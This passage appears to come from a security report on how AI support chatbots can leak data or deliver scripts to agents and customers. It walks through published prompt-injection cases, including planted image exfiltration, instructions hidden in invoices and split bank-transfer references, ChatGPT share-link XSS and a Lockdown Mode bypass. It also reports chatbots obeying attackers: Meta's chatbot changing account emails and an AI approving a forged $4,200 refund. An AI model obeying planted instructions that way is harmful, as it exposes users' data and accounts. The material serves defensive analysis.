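From September 28 to October 17, 2023, the intruder had access to files belonging to 134 Okta customers, fewer than 1% of the total. Some were HAR files, which are recordings of browser traffic that customers send to support staff to help trace a fault. These recordings include the cookies the browser sent. The intruder took session tokens from the files and used them to hijack the sessions of five customers.

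Five out of 134 isn't a success rate for replay, because only some of the files contained tokens, some tokens may have expired, and Bradbury doesn't say how many the intruder tried. The count of 134 also understated the wider breach. In late November, Okta admitted that the intruder had taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its customer support users (Krebs on Security, 2023).

Okta was slow to notice the intrusion. Two affected customers reported suspicious activity, 1Password on September 29 and BeyondTrust on October 2. Okta's investigators looked for people opening files through support cases, but the intruder had gone straight to a list of files, which the system logged as a different kind of event. Okta found the account only after BeyondTrust supplied a suspicious network address on October 13. It disabled the account and revoked the tokens it had found in the files on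 October 17, then revoked more on October 19 after a gap in the logs was discovered.

The case also suggests that an attacker who steals Tom's session might gain sessions at companies that have nothing to do with the chat. Customers send support agents screenshots, recordings and documents, some of which contain secrets the customers didn't notice. The attacker could download anything Tom is allowed to open.

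Expiry limits a stolen session only if the server enforces it. The cookie's Expires attribute tells Tom's browser when to delete its copy, but has no effect on the attacker's copy. Similarly, when Tom logs out, the server must stop accepting the session ID, because removing the cookie from his browser leaves the attacker's copy usable. Closing the browser is no substitute for this. It normally deletes cookies that have no expiry date, but MDN warns that browsers that restore the previous session can keep them indefinitely.

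A server can also check where a request comes from. After the breach, Okta let customers require administrators to log in again when it detected a change of network. A thief who replays a token from another country would fail this check, but one who connects through the same network might pass it. The check also makes employees log in more often if they move between the office network and a phone connection. Device-bound sessions instead tie the login to a key on the user's computer.

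A token's expiry doesn't undo changes the attacker has already made. According to Krebs on Security, the tokens from Okta could let intruders add or change authorised users on customers' accounts, and a user added that way remains after the token expires. Network and device checks also don't detect a script that acts inside Tom's open console, because its requests come from his own browser on his usual connection.

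## What images and links can leak without a script

A site that strips every script from its chatbot's answers may still display images and links. Without a script, these almost never leak a session cookie, because of how browsers choose which cookies to send. Some reports suggest that an image or link is enough to steal a login. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, describes how the security company Parameter could take over anyone's ChatGPT account "simply by sending them a link", but that link led to a page where a script ran.

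### Where a browser sends its cookies

Suppose an answer in Tom's console contains an ordinary image from `pictures.example`, a server that the attacker runs. Tom's browser chooses which cookies to attach to the image request based on where the request is going. It may attach cookies that `pictures.example` set earlier, which the attacker already knows. It leaves out Tom's login cookie, which belongs to `console.vendor.example`.

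The model doesn't know the cookie, so it can't include it in the image's address. In the attack on Lena, a script read the cookies and added them to an address.

An image address can also point to the console itself. Tom's browser would then attach his cookie, but it would send the request to the console's own server, so the attacker would receive nothing. At worst, the image could log Tom out or close a conversation, if the console did those things whenever a browser requested a certain address.

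Loading an outside image reveals some information about the reader. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso in May 2026, describes web pages with planted instructions that made ChatGPT add images to its summaries. The reader's browser fetched the images every time it displayed the summary, without a click. The researchers' server recorded the reader's IP address and browser type, the exact time, and sometimes the page that the request came from. Permiso does not list cookies among the data it received. The title of its first report to OpenAI mentioned XSS, but the revised title mentioned only data leakage and phishing. OpenAI marked the revised report as a duplicate of an earlier one, and Permiso's timeline mentions no fix.

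The time of an image request alone could help someone attacking a support chat. An image in the conversation would produce one request from the attacker's browser and another, from a different IP address, when Tom opened the chat. The attacker would learn that somebody else had read the conversation.

### An order number in an image address

An image can leak any information available to the model. Suppose the vendor's server includes Ines's latest order number, 4821, in the model's input, and someone has planted an instruction in a review of the steel kettle.

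1. Ines asks about the kettle, so the model's input includes the review. The planted instruction is to end the answer with a picture from `pictures.example` and to put the customer's order number in the picture's address.
2. The model writes an answer with a picture at `https://pictures.example/4821`.
3. The widget turns this into an image element, and Ines's browser requests the picture as soon as it draws the answer.
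4. The attacker's server records a request for `/4821`.

The request delivers the number even if the server returns an error instead of a picture. No code runs in Ines's browser, so a sanitiser that removes scripts but allows images from anywhere would not stop this.

If the model writes a link to the same address, the browser sends the number only if Ines clicks the link. Some messaging programs automatically fetch linked pages to show a preview, so no click is needed. But the fetch often comes from the messaging company's server, in which case it carries none of the reader's cookies.

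Johann Rehberger, who later found the token flaw in DeepSeek, showed in 2023 that Markdown images could leak conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat.

OpenAI now checks most web addresses before ChatGPT displays them, but in November 2025 Tenable's *HackedGPT* described a way around the check. Addresses on bing.com always passed, and Bing's search results use such addresses to forward readers to other sites. An attacker can't add private data to these addresses, because Bing fixes them in advance. The researchers therefore got Bing to index one page for each letter of the alphabet, so that ChatGPT could spell out a secret by displaying one image per letter. Leaking Ines's four-digit order number this way would take ten pages, one for each possible digit, and four images.

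Tenable's researchers also found that a model can leak only the data it can access. ChatGPT used a separate model to read web pages, and that model followed planted instructions but had no access to the user's data. The researchers made it include new instructions in its answer. ChatGPT, which did have the user's data, read those instructions as part of the conversation and followed them. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws, but several of the demonstrations still worked on GPT-5.

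By 2026 OpenAI had added Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for users at higher risk. It limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says the setting builds on existing protections against leaks through web addresses. OpenAI says it doesn't keep prompt injections out of the content that ChatGPT processes.

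Permiso's images loaded despite the existing protections. However, their addresses were the same for every reader and contained no private data, so the test doesn't show whether ChatGPT would still put a secret into an address. A small vendor's chat widget may not check addresses at all.

### Previews in ChatGPT

Two other ChatGPT flaws from 2026 depended on active content, though they could look like leaks through a link or an image. ChatGPT can turn HTML in a conversation into a small working page, called a preview, which runs in a restricted frame with a different origin from the main page.

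Goyal found a way for a preview's script to get out of that frame. When a victim followed a link to a shared conversation, the script ran with ChatGPT's own origin and used the victim's login to read a private conversation. It then sent data from that conversation to an outside server through an image request, as Willison (2026) explains in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*. The link and the image request could not have read the private conversation without the script. OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 26.

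The security company Check Point disclosed the second flaw, which involved pop-up windows, in November. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), a preview could open a window that escaped the frame's restrictions and Lockdown Mode. An attacker could use that window to send out chat messages, and in the desktop program the user didn't have to click anything. Check Point says the flaw could lead to theft of chat data, phishing and malware. OpenAI had already fixed it on September 18.

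### When an image did take a login cookie

In 2020, an attacker could take over a Microsoft Teams account using only an image. Tsarfati (2020) explains in *Beware of the GIF* that Teams kept a login token in a cookie that browsers sent to every subdomain of `teams.microsoft.com`. Microsoft used the cookie to check who was allowed to see an image.

An attacker could take over two of the subdomains, whose names suggest that developers used them for testing, and point them to their own server. The attacker could then send someone a message with a GIF stored on that server. When the victim viewed the message, the browser requested the GIF and attached the cookie, as it would for any other Teams subdomain. The attacker could use the token in that cookie to create a second token, which was enough to read the victim's messages and send messages as the victim.

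HttpOnly wouldn't have prevented this, because no script read the cookie. SameSite wouldn't have either, because the subdomains belonged to the same site. The cookie was marked Secure, but someone who controls a subdomain can get a certificate for encrypted connections to it. Microsoft corrected the two subdomains' records on March 23, 2020, the day Tsarfati reported the problem. He describes what attackers could have done and names no victims.

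Current browsers would still send such a cookie, because the Domain attribute is designed to work that way. Larkfield's vendor would be vulnerable if it had set Tom's login cookie for all of `vendor.example` and had also lost control of a forgotten subdomain. An attacker needs both mistakes, so this is probably rare.

### Tokens in the model's input

Browser settings can't protect a token that the application gives to the model. Suppose Larkfield wants its chatbot to look up orders, and the order system requires Ines's session token. The vendor's server could keep the token and attach it to each lookup the model triggers. A careless developer might instead write the token into the prompt so that the model can include it in each lookup. A planted instruction could then make the model send the token out in an image address, just like the order number.

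A token can also get into the model's input by accident. The order system might return a sign-in link with the order, and the lookup tool might pass the whole response to the model. A customer might paste a page address or an error report that contains a token.

How likely this is depends on the application. No public report seems to describe a support chatbot that leaked a session token in this way. In Tenable's demonstration, the closest case, ChatGPT's input included saved notes about the user, and image addresses leaked private information of that kind. In a support chat, the token would usually be a customer's. Tom's token would be at risk only if an AI feature in his console ran under his login and a developer had put his token in its prompt.

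### Tokens in page addresses

Some sites put a token in a page's address, for example in an emailed link that logs a customer in. When the page loads an image from another site, the browser may send all or part of the page's address to the image's server in the `Referer` header. The referrer policy of the site that served the page determines how much is sent.

Suppose Tom's console had the address `https://console.vendor.example/chat?token=31d4`. The table, based on web.dev's *Referer and Referrer-Policy best practices*, shows what an outside image server would receive over an encrypted connection.

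| Referrer policy | What the image server receives |
|---|---|
| `no-referrer` | Nothing |
| `strict-origin-when-cross-origin` | `https://console.vendor.example/` |
| `unsafe-url` | `https://console.vendor.example/chat?token=31d4` |

W3C's *Referrer Policy* makes the policy in the middle row the default, so the token normally stays out of the request. According to Can I use's *HTTP header*, Chrome and Edge have followed this default since version 85, Firefox since version 87 and Safari since version 15, all released more than five years ago. A site can still choose `unsafe-url`, and a developer might do so to get fuller visitor statistics.

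A bug in Chrome let an image's server set the referrer policy that the browser followed when it loaded the image, according to SC Media's *Google Chrome data leakage bug confirmed as actively exploited* (2025). The server could choose `unsafe-url` and receive the page's full address, including any login codes in it, which could be enough to take over an account.

Google fixed the bug in May 2025, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. SC Media doesn't report who the targets were or whether anyone lost an account. An attacker could now steal Tom's token this way only if the console put the token in its address and either the browser was outdated or the policy was unusually loose, which is an unlikely combination.

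### Links to false login pages

An attacker can also trick Tom into giving away his login. The stored conversation might include a chatbot message saying that his session has expired, with a link to log in again. The link opens a copy of the console's login page on the attacker's server. If Tom enters his password and the code from his phone, the server can pass both to the real console straight away. The console then issues the attacker a valid session token, so the attacker doesn't need Tom's existing cookie, which never leaves his browser.

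Permiso and Tenable both got ChatGPT to write links of this kind. In Permiso's tests, ChatGPT summarised a page correctly, then added a fake security alert about a new device on the user's account, with a link to click. Nothing on the screen showed that the alert came from the summarised page. Another version displayed a QR code, which moves the victim to a phone, bypassing any link checks in the desktop browser.

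These were demonstrations on ChatGPT, and no case of a support agent being phished through a chatbot's link seems to be public. Such phishing is still probably the most likely of these exceptions at a company like Larkfield, because it doesn't depend on a misconfigured cookie or a misplaced token. Browsers warn about known phishing sites but may miss new ones. A password manager normally wouldn't fill in Tom's password at the wrong address, but he could still type it.

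The attacker could type the same link into the chat as a customer, but Tom probably knows to be careful with links from strangers. He may be less careful with one that appears under the name of Larkfield's own chatbot.

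## How the code reaches a support agent or another customer

Even when a chatbot's answer runs as code, the attacker can't steal a support agent's or another customer's session unless that person opens the conversation. Companies and researchers often disagree about how serious a chatbot flaw is because nobody has tested whether the attack works when someone else opens the conversation.

### Self-XSS and blind XSS

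Self-XSS originally meant a scam in which someone persuades people, perhaps by promising a reward, to paste code into their own browser that takes over their account. Google's *Do-it-yourself XSS* explains that the company rejects reports of self-XSS because a web application can't stop someone from pasting code into the browser's developer tools. Microsoft (2025) also excludes them because they depend on deliberate actions by the user.

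Security testers now also use "self-XSS" for any script that runs only in the browser of the person who submitted it. A chatbot flaw is self-XSS if the attacker types a message, the answer contains a script, and nobody else loads that answer. Google's reason for rejecting self-XSS reports doesn't apply here, because the site could have displayed the answer as text. Google also advises researchers to list the steps an attacker would need to take to reach another user's data, and that advice does apply.

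How much those steps matter depends on who the other user is. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, considers XSS most severe when a user with few permissions can attack one with more. A support chat is an extreme example because anyone can open Larkfield's without an account, and Tom can read the conversations of every customer he is allowed to serve.

In blind XSS, the script runs in someone else's browser, usually on a page that the attacker can't see. The attack on Tom is an example. In The Hacker Blog's *Poisoning the Well*, the security researcher Matthew Bryant explains that testers often miss such flaws because they tend to use a script that opens an alert box, which they won't see if it opens on an employee's screen. Bryant used a script that notified him by email wherever it ran.

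Bryant had put scripts in the first-name and last-name fields of his account at GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names, and then forgotten about them. Later he phoned customer support about a domain. While the agent was having trouble looking up his account, Bryant received two emails alerting him that his scripts had run. They had run in GoDaddy's internal support panel and damaged the agent's page. A malicious script could have done anything the agent could do. On other calls, agents had been able to change his account details, transfer domains and delete the account.

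Bryant reported the flaw to GoDaddy on December 30, 2015. GoDaddy told him that it already knew about the flaw, and he confirmed the fix on April 27, 2016.

*Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program* describes how, in April 2019, Curry gave his Tesla a nickname that contained a script of the same kind. He noticed nothing until June, when a rock cracked the windshield and he asked for a repair through Tesla's app. A support agent looked up the car, and the script ran in a dashboard that showed the car's speed, temperature and tyre pressure. Curry got no response when he tried to open the dashboard's address himself, probably because it was available only inside Tesla's network. The script could still reach the dashboard because it ran in the support agent's browser, which was already inside the network.

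Neither case involved a chatbot, but if the script had been in a model's answer instead of the name, its route to the employee would have been the same as at Larkfield. Both researchers' scripts also sent back details of the employee's page from the employee's own browser, evidence that Cybernews doesn't report for Lena, Lenovo's chatbot. A tester can collect such evidence without taking a login, because a script that reports only the address of the page it runs in would show that it had reached an agent console.

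### The dispute over Eurostar's chatbot

In December 2025, the security company Pen Test Partners published four flaws in the website chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains between London and mainland Europe. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes the test by Ross Donald, who leads Pen Test Partners' core testing team.

A visitor's browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with every new message, as with some of the plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study. A guardrail on the server filtered out disallowed messages and signed the ones that passed, but the server verified only the latest message's signature. Donald could therefore rewrite earlier messages in his browser, send them along with a harmless new one, and get all of them to the model. He used this to extract the system prompt and the model's name.

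Eurostar had instructed the model to answer in HTML, with links to help articles, and the page displayed the answers without sanitising them. Donald got the model to return HTML of his choosing. According to Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026), he showed that the answers could include JavaScript, but he could target only himself and couldn't reach other customers' data.

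The server also accepted any text, even "hello", as the identifier of a conversation or message, although it normally used long random values. Donald saw "a clear path" from this to an attack in which one visitor's harmful answer would appear in another visitor's chat, but he didn't try it.

Michael D'Angelo, who writes as mldangelo and works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language model applications, replied that most of this was not a vulnerability at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

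1. A vulnerability generally means that someone has crossed a security boundary, for example by running code in another user's browser, and has demonstrated some harm.
2. The Eurostar test ran code only in the tester's own chat.
3. The test showed no access to other people's data and no unauthorised action.

Therefore Pen Test Partners found a web bug of low severity, along with some things worth tightening, but not four vulnerabilities.

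The second and third premises hold. Donald himself called the script self-XSS and said that the prompt injection did not expose other users' data.

The first premise is harder to accept as a definition of a flaw, because it makes the flaw's existence depend on how far the tester was allowed to go. D'Angelo notes that testing access to other users' conversations would have been out of scope, so the missing demonstration is weak evidence that the attack would have failed. The premise is more reasonable as a rule for deciding which reports a company should pay for. D'Angelo cites such a rule from HackerOne, another bug bounty company, which excludes self-XSS unless it affects other accounts. He also agrees that Eurostar needed to fix the HTML display, so the disagreement is mostly about how serious the flaw was.

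D'Angelo's doubts about the identifiers are well founded. A server that accepts "hello" doesn't check the identifier's format, but it may still check who owns the conversation, so that two visitors who both used "hello" would get separate chats. Donald's path to other customers would work only if the server also lacked this second check, and nobody tested whether it did.

A handoff would have changed the assessment more than anything else, because the chatbot would deliver the conversation to an employee as part of its normal work and the attacker wouldn't need a flaw in the identifiers. D'Angelo lists transcripts shown to support agents among the things that could turn self-XSS into a real attack. The employee's console would still have to run the HTML. If it also took its copy of the conversation from the visitor's browser, the attacker could write the chatbot's answer directly instead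 of getting the model to produce it.

The accounts of the test don't mention a handoff. Eurostar said the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts or internal platforms, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. If "internal platforms" includes the software that support agents use, a low severity rating was probably right for the chatbot as it stood. The rating would have become wrong if Eurostar had added a handoff without changing how the page displayed answers. A team adding one might easily not know that an old security report had relied on there being no handoff.

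Eurostar handled the report badly. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that Pen Test Partners first wrote on June 11, 2025, got no answer, and contacted the head of security through LinkedIn on July 7. Eurostar, which had meanwhile outsourced its reporting process, said it had no record of the report and suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

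### How Quarkslab took over an administrator's account

In June 2026, the security company Quarkslab described an attack that started in the tester's own chat and reached someone else's login. It took place on a customer's live system during a red team exercise, a simulated attack that a company orders on itself. To keep the customer anonymous, Quarkslab recreates the attack in a lab with an invented medical assistant called FailMed AI, where patients can see their records and ask a chatbot about them.

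The testers started with an ordinary account that had few permissions.

1. The chatbot set no limit on the number of messages, so the testers used a tool called Spikee to send it a prepared collection of attack prompts and looked through the answers. They noticed that the model would repeat a Markdown image on request and that the page would display it.
2. They then asked a harmless question about the user's health and told the model to add a piece of HTML to the end of its answer, exactly as written. The HTML was a frame with a script in its address. The script ran in the testers' own conversation.
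3. The site stored its login token in a cookie without HttpOnly, so the script could read it. At this point the testers could steal only their own cookie, a scenario they call "neither fun nor profitable".
4. Each conversation had a predictable web address. The site had no share button, but its server gave any conversation to any logged-in user who requested the address, without checking who owned it.
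5. An administrator who opened the address of the testers' conversation would load the harmful answer. The script would send the administrator's cookie to the testers' server, and the testers could use it to log in as the administrator.

The weakness in the fourth step is an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a well-known web flaw in which a server returns a record to anyone who knows its identifier, without checking that the record belongs to them. Even without a script, it would have let patients read each other's conversations. Donald suspected the same flaw at Eurostar but didn't test for it.

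Quarkslab's customer provides the best public example of a live system that met all five conditions. A report that stopped after the second step would have described self-XSS, and a company that followed HackerOne's rule could have refused to pay for it. Two further mistakes, both ordinary, let an attacker use the same script to take control of the whole platform.

Quarkslab's screenshots come from a lab, where it reproduced the findings with a custom model because the original was no longer available. They therefore can't show how readily the real chatbot wrote the markup. Quarkslab states that its team took over an administrator's account, but its detailed description of the last step mixes what happened with what an attacker could do. It doesn't identify the administrator or explain how the team got that person to open the link.

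If the chat were handed off to a support agent, the attacker would not need to persuade anyone to open a link, because agents open strangers' conversations all day as part of their job. Quarkslab also names support agents as possible victims, along with administrators who review flagged conversations.

The stolen cookie would probably have stayed valid long enough for an attacker to use it. The example token in Quarkslab's lab expires eight hours after the server issues it.

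### An instruction in a bank transfer

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (August 10, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company found at its own business bank, which it doesn't name. The bank had introduced a chatbot that could look up transactions and carry out tasks such as adding a beneficiary (someone the customer sends payments to).

One of the researchers asked the chatbot to add a beneficiary whose name contained an HTML image, and the chatbot's answer displayed the image. The bank's system blocked the best-known way of attaching a script to an image, but a less common way worked. The researcher got an alert box to appear within two minutes of first using the chatbot.

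The researchers then used a script from an outside server to request the account's email address from the bank's server and send it out. The browser automatically attached the login to this request, so the script didn't have to read a session cookie, and the researchers don't report whether it could have. They write that only the bank's extra login checks could have stopped such a script from emptying the account.

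The researchers acknowledge that the attack up to this point was mostly self-XSS, because an attacker would have had to persuade a customer to paste a strange message into the chat. They then looked for ways to get the instruction to the model without the customer's help.

The researchers' first idea was an invoice, since companies regularly receive invoices from strangers and might ask the chatbot to process them. They made a PDF with white text on a white background, which a person would overlook but the model would read. The text contained the harmful beneficiary name and an instruction to include the full name in the answer. When a customer uploaded the file and asked the chatbot to add the beneficiary, the script ran.

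Their second idea was the payment reference, the short text that a sender can attach to a transfer:

1. The attacker transfers a tiny amount to the victim's account, with an instruction in the reference.
2. The victim asks the chatbot to list the month's transactions.
3. The vendor's software gives the model the transactions, including the reference.
4. The model follows the instruction and writes markup into its answer, which runs in the victim's browser.

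The victim doesn't have to open a link or upload anything. The attacker needs the victim's account number, which many businesses print on their invoices.

The rules for euro bank transfers should have prevented this. They limit a reference to 140 characters and forbid angle brackets, which HTML tags require, so a script could hardly ever reach an ordinary web page through a transfer reference. The researchers got around these limits by writing the forbidden characters as abbreviations, splitting the text across two one-cent transfers, and adding an instruction to join the parts and decode them.

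This attack is better evidence than the DeepSeek one that a model can do more than pass markup along. The researchers had to avoid triggering the bank's safeguards, but their transfers contained no markup. The text followed a strict rule about permitted characters and was harmless to any program that only displayed it. It became markup only because the model decoded it. Encoding the model's answer would still have stopped the attack, and the bank seems to have fixed it that way.

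The demonstration falls a little short of the full attack because the customer's request in the video repeats some of the instructions. The researchers say they were using live banking systems and their company's real account, and didn't want to send too many transfers containing attack code. They think more work could fit all the instructions into one transfer reference. This seems plausible, but they haven't shown that an innocent question would have been enough.

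The researchers also say they didn't test whether the script could reach a support agent. During their later tests, the system automatically forwarded one of their conversations to a human. They note that if the bank's agent console displayed the HTML too, the script could have run there under an employee's login.

The bank at first said the flaw was "scoped only to your user" and could not be used against other customers. That was a fair description of the alert box, but not of the invoice or the transfers. The bank accepted this after the researchers explained further.

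The bank otherwise responded quickly. The researchers reported the flaw on July 13, 2026 and sent a reminder two days later. The bank acknowledged the report nine minutes after the reminder and said about two and a half hours later that the flaw should now be fixed. A quick retest that afternoon suggested the page now always encoded the chatbot's answers.

### Shared ChatGPT conversations

ChatGPT's share links are designed to let one person's conversation open in another person's browser. The missing check at Quarkslab's customer allowed the same thing by accident. Parameter used a share link for the attack it published in October 2026.

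The conversation contained an HTML preview and an interactive graph. The preview's restricted frame worked as intended, but Goyal got around it using the graph. To draw the graph, the main ChatGPT page loaded a mathematics library called MathLive, which also listened for messages about its on-screen keyboard. MathLive accepted these messages from any frame and allowed them to include HTML for the keyboard's layout. The preview sent a message containing HTML, which MathLive inserted into the main page. The inserted HTML created a new frame that inherited ChatGPT's origin.

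ChatGPT's Content Security Policy blocked scripts written directly into the page but allowed scripts from YouTube. A YouTube service returned a script that included text from the requested URL, and the researchers used it to run their own code in the new frame.

The researchers needed several attempts to deliver the attack to another person. The first version required the victim to use an app that the researchers controlled. The next used an HTML file attached to a conversation, but the link to the shared conversation included the file and not the graph. Without the graph, the victim's page didn't load MathLive, and nothing responded to the messages. In the version that worked, the model wrote both the graph and the HTML in an ordinary conversation.

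Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* describes a similar obstacle with an earlier flaw in ChatGPT. The attack relied on an uploaded file that only the uploader's account could open, so a shared conversation didn't work. Other accounts could download files attached to public GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), so the researcher used those instead.

A handoff can also leave out part of the conversation. Larkfield's vendor might pass the text to Tom's console but not the attachments, or pass only a summary. A script that runs in the widget could then fail to run in the console, even if the console displays HTML without sanitizing it.

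In the most reliable version of Parameter's attack, the victim had to open the link and click the Preview button. In a later version, the preview opened automatically, which the researchers reproduced three times in a separate account. According to KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026), the script read the session token before fetching the victim's recent chats. The researchers thus had access to another account's login token, but they report sending out only part of a private chat.

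| | Quarkslab's customer | Business bank | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attack reaches the victim | Address of a conversation that the server didn't protect | Invoice or bank transfer | Public share link |
| What the victim does | Opens the address | Uploads the invoice or asks about transactions | Opens the link, and in one version clicks once |
| What the script sends out | Session cookie | Email address on the account | Part of a private chat |
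| Whose account the testers used | An administrator's | Their own company's | A separate account |

In the attack on the bank, the attacker's text enters the victim's own conversation, so even a customer who is careful about links gets no warning. In the other two attacks, the victim may wonder why a stranger has sent them a chat.

The ChatGPT attack barely counts as prompt injection. The preview feature is meant for writing web pages on request, so the attacker could get the HTML without overriding the model's instructions. A guardrail that looked for attempts to do so would have had little to detect.

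The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reports that OpenAI reproduced the theft of private chat text and raised the flaw to its most serious category. OpenAI paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison considers "a bit cheap".

### Files and transcripts

Chat software can deliver a script to another person even if no model writes it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11952* (2025) covers a stored cross-site scripting flaw in version 2.3 of the Oct8ne chatbot. An attacker could put code into a conversation transcript that the software sends by email, and the code would run in the victim's browser. The entry doesn't specify whether the code would run in the email or on a web page that displayed the transcript. A web page seems more likely, since most email programs don't run scripts.

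According to INCIBE, an attacker could steal session cookies by uploading a PDF through the Tawk Live Chat chatbot. This flaw is harder to assess, because Microsoft usually rejects reports of scripts in PDFs on the grounds that they run in a restricted environment without the authority of the website's domain. A script confined to a PDF viewer couldn't read the website's session cookies. INCIBE could still be right if Tawk copied content from the file into its own page, and according to the flaw's description, Tawk did display the file without proper sanitisation.

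The remark about cookies is weak evidence either way, because INCIBE uses the same sentence for Oct8ne. It is probably standard wording rather than a test result. Both flaws have a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10.

A vendor that had read only about Lena might make its chatbot's answers safe but leave these routes open. Tom needs to read customers' attachments, and he may trust a transcript because his employer's software produced it.

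A forged conversation can also mislead a support agent without running any code. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes support consoles that turn quoted lines in an email into separate messages from whoever the quotation names. An attacker can fake an entire earlier exchange in one email, including a reply from the support team approving a refund. In the paper's example, the console displayed this reply as a genuine approval, and the AI system handling the request accepted a refund of $4,200. Sanitising the email would make no difference, because the forgery is ordinary text.

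### Have criminals used this attack?

Researchers and hired testers carried out these demonstrations, and none of their accounts names anyone who lost a session to a criminal. The Hacker News notes that Parameter reports no real-world use of the ChatGPT flaw. The lack of reported thefts is only moderate evidence that criminals haven't tried such attacks, because a theft at Larkfield might leave no visible trace except a broken image in one of thousands of conversations, and a company that noticed it might not tell the public.

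Criminals do seem to have abused a support chatbot in a simpler way. In June 2026, hackers claimed they had broken into prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to change the email addresses on them, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. The claims coincided with takeovers of several accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

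The hackers didn't need a script, a cookie or a support agent, because the chatbot itself could change an account. Criminals have little reason to use markup when a chatbot has such powers and checks identity poorly. This may partly explain why the known cases of cookie theft through a chatbot come from researchers.

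## Defences and what each one stops

If any one of the attack's five conditions fails, the attacker doesn't get Tom's session cookie. Some conditions are much easier to remove than others. A few defences protect the cookie but still let a hostile script act in Tom's console.

### Filters on customers' messages

A website can try to keep the model from writing harmful markup by controlling what customers type. Cybernews advises companies to accept only characters, data types and formats on an approved list, encode problematic characters, and limit message length. A list that left out angle brackets would have rejected both the message to Lena, Lenovo's chatbot, and the one Quarkslab's testers used, because both contained HTML.

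Restricting the characters in a customer's message, as Cybernews advises, doesn't stop the model from writing markup that the message doesn't contain. The rules for euro transfers already impose a very similar restriction, but in the attack on the business bank, researchers at Positive Security still got markup into the chatbot's answer. Any list of allowed characters that lets customers write ordinary sentences also lets an attacker describe an image in words.

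An attacker can also get around a limit on message length by spreading instructions over several messages, because the model reads the whole conversation. The message to Lena was about 400 characters long, so a 200-character limit would have blocked it, but it would also have blocked many honest complaints.

A filter on the chat box checks only what passes through it, so it misses reviews and may miss the text inside an uploaded invoice. It also frustrates customers who paste an error message with angle brackets. It will stop some careless attackers but adds almost nothing if the page displays answers safely.

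### Filters and refusals in the model

A vendor can also add a filter that looks for prompt injection, or rely on the model's training to refuse. The bank seems to have had some such protection, but the researchers couldn't tell which part of the system blocked their first attempt at a script.

Instructions in the invoice set off the safeguards more easily when they were written as a direct order to the bank's AI than as a polite explanation of why the full name should appear in the answer. The filter apparently reacted to the typical wording of attacks, which an attacker can easily change.

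Before the fix, the bank's chatbot sometimes encoded the markup in a name and sometimes didn't, and it encoded complicated markup more often. A page that encodes answers does it every time, so the encoding probably came from the model and not from output encoding on the page.

Other recent evidence is more favourable to models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that closed-source models followed planted instructions at a rate of 0.6%. But even a low rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Positive Security concludes that filters against prompt injection or malicious input are currently insufficient. It tested only one bank, but the forged histories in Kaya and colleagues' study and the planted reviews also support its conclusion.

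Filters and refusals are still useful as an extra layer. If a sanitiser has an undiscovered bug, fewer attackers can exploit it when the model usually refuses injected instructions.

Checking the model's answers is more promising than checking customers' messages, because malicious markup has to appear in the answer before a browser can run it, however the attacker disguised the request. OWASP recommends monitoring outputs for unusual patterns. A shop's chatbot hardly ever needs to output a script, so false alarms would be rare. If the system only logs the answer, though, the alarm may come after the victim's browser has run the script.

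### Safe rendering on every screen

Safe rendering removes the second condition regardless of what the model writes. *Trusting AI Output?*, from the login software company Auth0, shows the shortest version of the fix, which is to replace `innerHTML` with `textContent`.

The fix is right, but Auth0's example would be a poor test of a widget because it relies on a script element, and browsers don't run script elements that a page inserts through `innerHTML`.

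If answers need formatting, the vendor has to sanitise their HTML everywhere they appear, including the agent console. Doing this in one shared piece of display code is safer than fixing each place separately, because developers who add a new screen don't have to remember to add the sanitisation themselves.

Cybernews also recommends sanitising content before storage. This helps if a screen lacks its own protection, but it doesn't clean answers that are already stored. Sanitised HTML can also become dangerous again when a browser parses it a second time. MDN's *setHTML() / Sanitizer explictly call out that re-parsing (mXSS) is still a danger* (2026), a request for a warning in the documentation, describes this risk in a page that cleans some HTML, reads the result back, saves it in a database and later inserts it without cleaning it again. A widget and an agent console could easily split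 these steps between them.

### The browsers' Sanitizer API

Until recently, developers who wanted to sanitise HTML in the browser needed a library such as DOMPurify. Browsers have now begun to include a sanitiser of their own, the Sanitizer API. With it, a widget can replace

`message.innerHTML = answer`

with

`message.setHTML(answer)`

The second line parses the answer, removes the unsafe parts and puts the rest into the page. MDN's *Element* explains that `setHTML` always removes script elements and event attributes, even if the developer's own settings allow them. A developer who permits too much formatting by mistake therefore still doesn't permit scripts. In an example from Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, the default settings also remove an image but keep the heading around it. A vendor that wants product pictures has to allow images, and should then restrict their sources.

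Braun's *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* explains that a sanitizer library usually returns a cleaned string, which the page inserts in a second step. The browser then parses the HTML again, possibly in a different context, which makes mutation attacks possible. According to web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*, the browser's built-in API is meant to remove this double parsing. The API also gets fixes through browser updates, so customers don't have to wait for the widget vendor to update a library.

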